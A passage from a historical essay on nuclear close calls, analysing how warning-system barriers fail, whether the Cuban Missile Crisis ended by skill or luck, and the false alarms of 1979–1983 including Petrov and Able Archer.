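The chance that an alarm leads to a launch is then about one in 316, more than 30 times the earlier figure. The chance of at least one launch in 100 alarms rises from 1 per cent to 27 per cent, and almost all the danger comes from the few alarms that happen in a crisis. Testing one barrier at a time would not reveal the increased risk, because each barrier still fails one time in ten.

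The gap is also large for an alarm that has already got past some of the barriers:

| Barriers that have already failed | Chance of a launch, independent failures | Chance of a launch, common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| One | 0.1% | 3% |
| Two | 1% | 17% |
| Three | 10% | 47% |

In the right-hand column, each failure makes it more likely that the alarm came during a crisis, when the remaining barriers are also weak.

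Barriers can also compensate for each other. Commanders who know that a radar gave a false alarm last week will probably doubt its next one, so the true risk could be lower than the figure that assumes barriers fail independently. The numbers here are invented and can't measure how dangerous real alarms were, but they illustrate how a historian who knows how often each barrier failed, but not why, could misjudge the risk by a factor of 30.

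### What failed and what held

If an alarm gets past the crew and the second sensor before the commanders stop it, one historian could write that half of the barriers failed, and another that the system worked with a barrier to spare, since the president never had to decide. Both accounts would be accurate. In the table, the chance of a launch at that point is either 1 or 17 per cent, depending on why the first two barriers failed. The lower figure is more plausible if the crew was badly trained and the second sensor happened to be under repair, and the higher one if everybody believed the warning because they were expecting a war.

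The commanders stopped the alarm, but this is weak evidence that they would do so again, just as one safe drive home was weak evidence of who drove. A failure can be much more informative. If designers expect a sensor to give one false alarm in 1,000 years and it gives one in its second year, their estimate was almost certainly wrong.

It also matters whether a planned safeguard or improvisation stopped the incident. After a miswired alarm at Volk Field in 1962, an officer drove onto the runway to stop armed interceptors from taking off, which nobody had planned for. Had the officer not done so, the pilots would still have had to take off, find an aircraft and decide to shoot at it. The incident is therefore good evidence that the alarm system was poor, but much weaker evidence that a nuclear explosion was close.

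People tend to credit whoever acted last with preventing the war. Levy compares this to blaming a lost football game on a pass dropped near the end, when many earlier plays also affected the result. An officer who dismisses a false warning deserves praise, but the outcome may have depended just as much on a president who had ended a crisis the week before.

Close calls are also a biased sample, because alarms that the first barrier stops leave little trace in the archives. A long list of incidents means little without the total number of alarms. With that total, historians could begin to distinguish between the two versions of the example. Out of 1,000 alarms, about one would get past all three barriers if the failures were independent, but about seven would if they had a common cause.

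### How experts judge what nearly happened

Experts tend to accept the close calls that suit their theories. Tetlock described this tendency in a 1998 paper subtitled *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*. He asked specialists for political forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s and went back to them once the results were known. Those who had been wrong often said their prediction had almost come true. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for instance, could point to the attempted coup of August 1991. Those who had been right were less inclined to think history had nearly gone the other way.

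Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law, and who liked explanations that leave nothing unresolved, were more likely to deny that history could easily have turned out differently. A firm believer in deterrence, for example, would tend to deny that the Cold War nearly became a nuclear war.

In an experiment on the Cuban missile crisis, experts estimated how likely a peaceful ending had been on each day, and how likely all the more violent endings had been. Some experts judged the violent endings as a single group, while others first divided them into six kinds and judged each separately. The six estimates added up to more than the estimate for the single group, although they covered the same events. For instance, an expert might put the chance of any violent ending at 20 per cent but give each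 of the six kinds 8 per cent, which adds up to 48 per cent.

Knowing how events turned out makes people think the outcome was always likely, a tendency called hindsight bias. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, recommends counterfactuals as a defence against this bias and against the illusion that leaders had events under control. The experts Tetlock and Lebow studied did become more open to other outcomes when they imagined them in detail. But the more effort people put into imagining alternatives, the greater the risk that they assign too much probability to too many of them. Historians may therefore overestimate the danger of the missile crisis if they have spent years listing ways it could have gone wrong, or underestimate it if they have studied only how it was settled.

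People who live through a near-miss may also draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define near-misses as events in which chance helped to avert failure. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager whose mission escaped by chance about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. One group also read about earlier near-misses, and that group took more risks because the situation felt safer, although the calculated risk was no lower.

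*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and deepwater oil drilling, and found that people took fewer precautions after a near-miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The Grand Forks fire of 1980 fits this finding, since the government left the same missiles on alert for almost ten more years, although budgets and military priorities also played a part.

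Confidence is a poor guide to whether an official was right. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions were factual, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and even when officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 per cent" to everything. Spending two minutes reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved scores, mainly by making officials more cautious.

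Friedman also tested whether the wording of a question affected officials' estimates. Half of the officials might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they came to 110 per cent. Officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. This could be dangerous in a warning centre, where the statement on the screen is that an attack has begun. Friedman advises considering several explanations at once, which in a warning centre would include a faulty sensor.

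Officials answering a survey try less hard than they would in a real emergency, so these results reflect their first impressions. The results also cannot directly correct estimates of nuclear danger, because many of the survey's statements were true, whereas nuclear war is rare. Statements that officials rated at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time, but this does not justify raising Bundy's estimate of the risk of war in the missile crisis from one in 100 to one in three. The survey is a reason to give little weight to how sure officials sound, whether they say that everything was under control or that the world was minutes from war.

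### Questions to ask of each case

For the missile crisis and the false alarms that followed it, these questions are the most useful:

- What exactly would have had to change, and how easily could it have?
- Would the change have led to an accident, a launch or a war, and how likely was each further step?
- Which barriers were left, and had anyone put them there for that purpose?
- Could the cause of the first failures have defeated the remaining barriers as well?
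- Would most other people in the same post have made the same decision?
- What might have stopped the escalation later?
- What did the witnesses know at the time, and does their account support a view they already held?

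## The Cuban Missile Crisis: skill or luck

In the summer of 1962 Khrushchev began secretly sending troops and nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, which the United States had tried to overthrow at the Bay of Pigs the year before, and probably also to offset the American lead in long-range missiles. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. Kennedy learned of them two days later and spent most of a week meeting secretly with a group of advisers called the ExComm. On 22 October he revealed the missiles on television, demanded their removal and announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine.

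Soviet ships carrying more missiles turned back. On 26 October Khrushchev offered privately to withdraw the missiles already in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next day he publicly asked for the removal of American Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove the Jupiters, provided Moscow kept the promise secret. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

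### The case for skill

Several advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites immediately, and Kennedy leaned that way at first. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not guarantee that air strikes would destroy every missile, and the strikes would have killed Soviet soldiers before Khrushchev had a chance to back down. A blockade gave Khrushchev several days to reconsider, and Kennedy could still order an attack if it failed.

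On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. The ExComm had agreed beforehand to bomb the battery responsible if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had also prepared a fallback and was willing to propose a public trade of the Cuban and Turkish missiles through the United Nations.

Khrushchev showed restraint too. *Revisiting the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Haas, 2023) quotes the historians Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who write that on the night of Kennedy's speech, Soviet leaders ordered General Issa Pliyev, their commander in Cuba, not to use any nuclear weapon unless Moscow told him to. Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded, and Khrushchev refused.

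Kennedy's admirers were the first to make the case for skill, and their account was misleading. His aides Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, and then Robert Kennedy in the memoir *Thirteen Days*, wrote that the president made Khrushchev back down by staying firm. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* calls this the "finest hour" interpretation and points out that it concealed the deal over Turkey, which stayed secret for about 25 years. Sorensen later admitted that he had cut references to an explicit deal when he edited *Thirteen Days*.

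The deal is better evidence of skill than the firmness described in the memoirs, because it gave Khrushchev a reason to stop. In a 1997 review in *The Wilson Quarterly*, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, reports that Gaddis and the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali credit both leaders for being willing to risk humiliation to avoid a war.

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato go further and treat the American deliberations as a model of rational policymaking. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) objects that ten days of debate never produced an agreement between hawks and doves, and that Kennedy acted behind the backs of many of his advisers. Bernstein also thinks the discussions were poor. Hardly anyone in the ExComm considered that Khrushchev might be trying to defend Cuba or respond to the Jupiter missiles in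 Turkey, and Kennedy had apparently forgotten that the Jupiters were already there. These are good reasons to doubt the committee, but they matter less for Kennedy's main decisions, some of which he made against its advice.

Another president might have decided differently. Army and Marine generals told Kennedy he would have to invade. Two hours before his speech, Senator Richard Russell urged him to assemble a force and "clean out that situation", according to Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. Senator William Fulbright thought an invasion less risky than a blockade, since stopping a Soviet ship meant confronting the Soviet Union directly. A report from the United States Institute of Peace concludes that the outcome could have been very different under another president. If so, Kennedy's caution was skilful, but his being in office was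 partly luck.

### Two spy planes and a false missile

Two of Pliyev's subordinates ordered the attack on the U-2 over Cuba when they could not reach him, though Kennedy's advisers assumed that the order had come from Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had to explain the attack to Khrushchev afterwards in a report, one of the Soviet files described in the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*. It is less clear whether the two officers disobeyed their orders or interpreted them broadly, since they were expecting an American attack and were allowed to fire in self-defence.

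The sociologist Glaeser argues that moving forces from peacetime routines to crisis positions made them harder for both leaders to command, while each leader believed the other still controlled his own forces. This made accidents more dangerous, because each side was likely to mistake the other's accidents for deliberate acts.

On the same day, a U-2 from Alaska that was collecting radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters to protect it. Blanton points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be* that the American fighters carried nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

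Accounts of the flight differ on what saved the pilot. Katzenstein writes that the Soviet fighters held their fire at the last moment. The journalist Michael Dobbs, who reconstructed the flight in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), found that they could not climb high enough to reach the U-2. A nuclear explosion would have required the Soviet and American fighters to meet and an American pilot to fire, but the fighters never met. The greater danger was probably that Soviet commanders would think the plane was scouting for an attack.

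American forces had several other mishaps, including the alarm that a bear set off at Duluth. On 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Somebody had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. The facility that normally warned the operators about satellites was busy watching for a Soviet missile test. The expected moment of impact passed without an explosion. Bernstein adds that the Strategic Air Command announced its move to DEFCON 2, the highest alert short of war, over an open channel, and that the Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California during the crisis.

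The American records of these events are good, and they support Sagan's conclusion that Kennedy did not have full control of his nuclear forces. But there is no sign that Soviet leaders came close to mistaking the test launch for an attack, and the report about Tampa concerned a single missile. Most of these mishaps were several steps away from a nuclear explosion.

### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Burr and Blanton (2002) note in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October American warships found one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. It surfaced that evening. The ships' logs confirm these events, but the evidence about the nuclear torpedo consists of Soviet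 sailors' memories, published more than 30 years later.

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, gave the best-known account. B-59 had been out of contact for two days, its batteries were running down and the heat was unbearable. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun. He shouted that they would blast the Americans and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm him, and Savitsky decided to surface.

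Two other officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, remembered a second scare after B-59 had surfaced. Peace News summarises their accounts, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used in *Nuclear Folly* (2021). An American plane fired tracer bullets close to the submarine and dropped blinding flares. Savitsky hurried below and ordered the crew to aim the torpedo at the destroyer *Cony*. The signals officer, following him down, got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov, who was still above, saw the *Cony* flashing an apology and called off the preparations.

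In his only known public statement, at a conference in Moscow in 1997, Arkhipov also placed the danger after the submarine surfaced. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead and a captain too dazzled to understand what was happening. He said the captain could have dived and concluded that a war had started, but presented this as a hypothetical. He did not mention his own part, and used the word "nuclear" only when referring to a newspaper headline. The National Security Archive, which published the statement in English, reads it as an implicit confirmation.

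Many details are still in dispute:

- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said that Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In the Peace News version the crew later closed the torpedo tube doors, so it apparently did.
- Peace News reports that B-59 had received the American notice explaining the practice depth charges. Hellman, who wrote the Stanford reading, suspects that the details never reached the submarine.
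- In the usual story, three officers had to agree before firing. According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?*, the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be aboard.
- Other submarine commanders reportedly did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order.

None of the people who described Savitsky's order witnessed his exchange with Arkhipov on the conning tower. Savitsky died before the story came out. The captains' report from December 1962 does not mention any such incident, as one would expect whether nothing happened or they were hiding it. Savitsky probably did order the torpedo readied, since three men who were aboard remembered it. But Leonenko's and Mikhailov's accounts gained attention only after Orlov's story was famous, so they may not be fully independent of it.

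If these accounts are broadly right, a small change could have led to a launch. Arkhipov might have gone below first, or travelled on another submarine. A launch would still have required Savitsky to persist, the crew to obey and the torpedo to work. But the barriers inside the submarine shared a weakness, because everyone was hot, exhausted and cut off from news. Arkhipov differed from the others mainly in what he could see while he stayed above, which gave him information that did not depend on the mood below.

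A hit would have killed hundreds of American sailors and been the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Kennedy would then have had to choose a response, so nuclear war would not have been automatic. He had just decided not to retaliate for the shooting down of the U-2, but this decision would have been much harder, and he would not have known whether Khrushchev had ordered the attack. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a nuclear explosion at sea was narrowly avoided than the common claim that Arkhipov saved the world.

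Whether Arkhipov's part counts as luck depends on how many officers had to agree to fire the nuclear torpedo, which is disputed. If Soviet procedure required three, the procedure worked roughly as intended. If two were normally enough, B-59 had an extra safeguard only because Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

### The weapons that an invasion would have met

An American invasion of Cuba was a more likely route to nuclear war. The National Security Archive (2013) lists the warheads that the Soviet Union sent:

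| Weapon | Warheads | Likely use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R-12 missiles | 36 | Targets in the United States |
| R-14 missiles | 24, never unloaded | Targets in the United States |
| FKR cruise missiles | 80 | Guantanamo naval base and invasion forces |
| Luna short-range rockets | 12 | Troops landing on the beaches |
| Bombs for Il-28 aircraft | 6 | Ships and troops near Cuba |
| Submarine torpedoes | 4 | Warships |

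American intelligence located none of these warheads. Analysts mistook the FKRs for ordinary coastal defence missiles and thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were more than 40,000. On 27 October the Joint Chiefs recommended a large air strike within two days and an invasion a week after that.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders had permission to use the 98 tactical weapons (the FKRs, Lunas and bombs). In September, Malinovsky's ministry drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use them against an invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally. Radchenko and Zubok, who had access to newer Soviet files, doubt that commanders had this authority. On 27 October, Moscow sent another order categorically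 banning the use of the weapons without its permission. It would have had little reason to do so if everyone in Cuba already understood that they had no permission.

The weapons had no coded locks, so the ban on firing them depended on officers obeying it. The National Security Archive and the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* both judge that Soviet troops would very probably have used them against a landing. McNamara was shocked to learn about the weapons in 1992 and put the chance of nuclear war after an invasion at 99 per cent. This seems too high, because Pliyev had explicit orders not to fire and some warheads were still on a ship in port. But officers in Cuba had just shot down an American plane without asking Moscow, and an invasion would have put them under much greater pressure, possibly with their communications cut. Even a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war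 would have made an invasion extremely dangerous.

How close the United States came to invading is a separate question. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that Kennedy would have ordered an invasion, and a 50 per cent chance that Soviet troops would then have used a nuclear weapon. The risk of nuclear use by this route would have been 10 per cent. If Kennedy's willingness to trade the missiles publicly had reduced the chance of an invasion to 2 per cent, the risk would have been 1 per cent. Soviet records can help to establish how the troops would have responded to an invasion, but the tenfold difference between these estimates comes entirely from assumptions about Kennedy.

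Blanton asks what would have happened if Khrushchev had held out for another day or two. Kennedy had a fallback, so the most likely result was a public trade, which would have embarrassed him without causing a war. A president without a fallback, or one who had already bombed the missile battery on 27 October, would have been much closer to an invasion.

### One in three and one in 100

Kennedy put the odds of any war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even, while Bundy put the odds of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. People often quote the two figures as estimates of the same thing.

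Kennedy's one-in-three chance of war and Bundy's one-in-100 chance of nuclear war are consistent only if a war had about a 3% chance of turning nuclear. That might have seemed reasonable to someone who thought an invasion of Cuba would involve only conventional weapons, but it is very hard to believe given the 98 tactical warheads we now know were there. Either Kennedy's figure was too high or Bundy's was too low, or both.

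They also judged the danger from different positions. Kennedy gave his estimate soon after a crisis whose outcome had been his responsibility. Bundy published his in the 1980s, long after the crisis had ended well, in a book that defended Kennedy's course. He also based his low figure on the belief that both leaders were prudent and in firm control of their forces. The belief in their prudence holds up fairly well, but the U-2 incidents and B-59 are evidence against their firm control. Bundy did not find his own figure reassuring, adding that the risk of nuclear war "can be very small indeed and still much too large for comfort".

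Hellman, who has worked on nuclear risk for decades, puts the chance that a crisis like this one would escalate to full-scale nuclear war above 10 per cent. He thinks B-59 alone justifies the estimate. His argument relies heavily on the least well-documented event of the crisis and ignores the decisions that would have come between a torpedo and full-scale war. The danger of an invasion supports his estimate better, at least for some use of nuclear weapons.

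### Reasons to think the danger was smaller

Some participants thought the fear was exaggerated. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, considered the risk of nuclear war low and thought the United States had let the Soviet Union off too easily. Treasury Secretary Dillon recalled thinking that an invasion might become necessary but would carry no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Schelling expected a humiliating Soviet defeat and, according to Katzenstein, could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious.

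Their confidence came mostly from American nuclear superiority. By Bernstein's count, the United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo and the Soviet Union about 250, so Khrushchev had strong reason not to start a nuclear war. But Dillon did not know that Soviet troops had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, so his confidence about invading deserves little weight.

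The documents provide a better argument for scepticism. By 25 October Soviet leaders were already deciding to pull back the long-range missiles, Kennedy was looking for a way to trade, and neither leader was willing to start a war over Cuba. On this view, the most frightening events happened while a settlement was already under way, and each would have led to war only if further mistakes had overridden what both leaders wanted. This is a strong reason to think that a deliberate war was unlikely, but it is less reassuring about events like B-59, where the officers did not know that the two leaders were close to an agreement.

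*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the literature from Marine Corps University, finds that newer overviews tend to treat the crisis as a near-catastrophe that ended in a lucky draw rather than an American victory. It cites Plokhy's book and Martin Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020), which places the crisis within American nuclear policy since 1945. Plokhy focuses mainly on how badly each side misread the other, but he also credits both leaders' fear of nuclear war with helping them end the crisis.

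Katzenstein also treats fear as central. If nuclear superiority decided such contests, he argues, the huge American lead should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and encouraged Kennedy to bomb them. Instead, at the height of the crisis, both leaders stopped trying to calculate the odds and came to dread a war that might start without either choosing it. This fits Jervis's argument that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious even when they are far ahead, but it fits Schelling's theory less well, because the danger frightened the side applying the pressure as much as its target.

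### A danger the leaders had made

Khrushchev's plan depended on secrecy, and one of his generals had told him that palm trees would hide the missiles. Officers who surveyed the sites in July found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground, but Khrushchev apparently never learned this. Radchenko and Zubok, in *Blundering on the brink*, call the operation a badly thought-out gamble that needed improbably good luck to succeed.

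Kennedy had also contributed to the crisis. His government had sponsored sabotage in Cuba and gone ahead with the missiles in Turkey. In September he had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, which made it hard for him to accept them in October. He regretted this on the first day of the crisis, telling the ExComm, "Last month I should have said we don't care."

Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, argues that the United States could have tolerated the missiles, since it later lived with a Soviet arsenal more than ten times as large. If so, Kennedy accepted what he thought was at least a one-in-three chance of war to gain very little. Bundy's reply was that Kennedy's warnings had been too clear, and Congress too determined, for him to do nothing. Bundy may be right about October, but he is also admitting that the warnings had removed the safest option.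 Kennedy also had choices besides doing nothing. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised him on 18 October to try private diplomacy first, since he could still try other measures if it failed. The ExComm never seriously considered this.

The blockade was much safer than an air strike, but enforcing it meant hunting submarines, which led American ships to drop explosives around one armed with a nuclear torpedo.

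Skill explains why there was no air strike and no invasion. Kennedy and Khrushchev both had good opportunities to escalate, refused them under pressure, and found terms they could both accept. Since an invasion was probably the most likely way for the crisis to turn nuclear, they deserve much of the credit for how it ended. Their skill does not explain why B-59 did not fire its torpedo, or why nobody fired on a plane over Siberia. Those outcomes depended on people neither leader was directing, and the one on B-59 may have depended on an officer getting stuck in a conning tower. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also produced the crisis through their own decisions, so a fair account of how well they managed nuclear danger in 1962 has to include what they did that summer as well as in October.

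## False alarms and war scares, from 1979 to 2026

Kennedy and Khrushchev had almost two weeks to find out what was happening in Cuba and correct some of their mistakes. A warning of incoming missiles leaves a president only minutes, so the checks between the sensor and the president have to work almost at once. The records of the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show which checks worked, but the Soviet and Russian records are much thinner.

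### From the sensor to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, described the American warning system. Satellites would detect the heat of the rockets soon after launch. Coastal radars would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and northern radars would pick up land-based missiles a few minutes after that. The system used both heat sensors and radar because something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

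The satellites and radars sent all their data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon and a backup post in Maryland. The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to the other three posts, so officers there could check NORAD's analysis against it.

If something looked worrying, duty officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and a missile attack conference would bring in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980 the duty officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

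| Date | What set off the threat assessment conference |
| --- | --- |
| 3 October 1979 | A radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data reached NORAD's live displays |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet navy launched four missiles in training, and one seemed to have an unusual path |
| 3 June 1980 | A computer chip failed |

The first check clearly stopped most alarms. We know much less about the second. None of four alarms got through to the president, but at 95 per cent confidence that rules out only a chance above about 53 per cent that any one alarm would get through. There was also very little time. On 3 October the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning about a missile apparently launched off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel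 Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

Officers are usually right to doubt a warning, because faults are so much more common than attacks. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the chance that an alarm is real is

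(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.1%

If a severe crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm would be about 50 per cent likely to be real. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous when the people who receive it already expect an attack.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Attack-simulation software that staff were using to test a computer had somehow got into the live warning display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how convincing the display was. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, Brown wrote, officers in Nebraska and the Pentagon noticed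 that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on alert.

Brown wanted to reassure Carter, but his main point is sound. Engineers had installed the direct lines from the sensors so that people could catch an error at NORAD, and people used them to catch this one. This is good evidence for design. But NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. If submarines close to the coast had really fired, the president might have had almost no time left by then.

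The incident also exposed some poor decisions. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests and been told there was no money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained privately that such errors were extremely dangerous, Washington called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought Brezhnev had a point, and wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

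At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200. A faulty chip was corrupting the messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers saw nothing wrong.

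Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes, officers at all the posts concluded that the data were false, because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the attacks shown differed from post to post. The duty officer at the Pentagon still called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that everybody knew there was no threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off, as was routine for such conferences, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault. This set off the alarm again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

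Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war. The evidence supports them, because the bombers stayed on the ground and nobody recommended a launch. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objected that the same fault could have been far more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. In response to the alarms, NORAD changed the format of its messages and installed a display of the outgoing ones. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's figures with the direct data before alerting the bombers.

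In the most frightening story from these years, Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say it was a false alarm. Robert Gates, who had worked for Brzezinski, published the story in 1996 and blamed an exercise tape, which points to November 1979. Lewis and Pelopidas place it in June 1980, which better fits the hour of the calls and the 220 and 2,020 missiles that appeared on screens that night. If the story is broadly right, an alarm that duty officers already disbelieved nearly reached the president because the warning got to Brzezinski before the correction did.

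### What Petrov did

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). A satellite system that had been in service for about a year reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted this. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, gave his own account of the incident in a Russian military journal in 1993, so Petrov's is not the only one. *Nuclear Near Miss*, from Johnson's Russia List, attributes the alarm to a satellite that registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

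Historians depend on interviews Petrov gave years later to explain his reasons. He said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he didn't trust the new satellites. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have detected the missiles until several minutes after launch, so this can only have confirmed a judgement he had already made.

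Retellings have exaggerated Petrov's role. His job was to assess the warning and report it, and he had no authority to launch missiles or order a launch. It is also unclear how far he disobeyed. Procedure required him to inform his superiors, and he did, but he told them the warning was wrong.

Popular accounts also assume that Soviet leaders would have launched if Petrov had called the attack real. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, doubts that they expected an attack at all, because the General Staff was so ready to ignore an expensive warning system. That readiness is weaker evidence than Miles suggests, because the generals were agreeing with Petrov, who had called the alarm false. It would have been harder for them to dismiss a report from him that the attack was real.

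They would still have had reasons to doubt it. They too could have asked why the Americans had sent only five missiles, and the radars would have detected none. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet specialist in nuclear command, told researchers that false alarms were frequent, according to Lewis and Pelopidas. But less than four weeks earlier, Soviet air defence forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, believing firmly that it was a spy plane. The leader, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill, and there was little time. Miles says the satellites could give at most 25 minutes' warning, while Lewis and Pelopidas say leaders would have had eight to ten minutes to order retaliation.

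In the earlier invented example of four barriers, an alarm that got past the crew would lead to a launch about one time in 1,000 if the other three failed independently. If everybody expected war and each of those three failed half the time, it would lead to a launch one time in eight. A Soviet launch in September 1983 was probably unlikely even without Petrov, but how unlikely depends on what Soviet leaders believed that autumn. Historians have argued about what those leaders believed during Able Archer.

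### Able Archer

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. In the usual account, Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. That account began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and later described telegrams from Moscow about an alert at American bases. The KGB had started Project RYaN, which collected possible signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

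The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews the work of American intelligence agencies, investigated the 1983 war scare in 1989 and completed its report in February 1990. It concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported when the study became public. The board criticised a 1984 intelligence estimate that had found that the Soviets did not genuinely fear imminent war. But on Able Archer, it wrote only that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and that the depth of that concern was hard to gauge.

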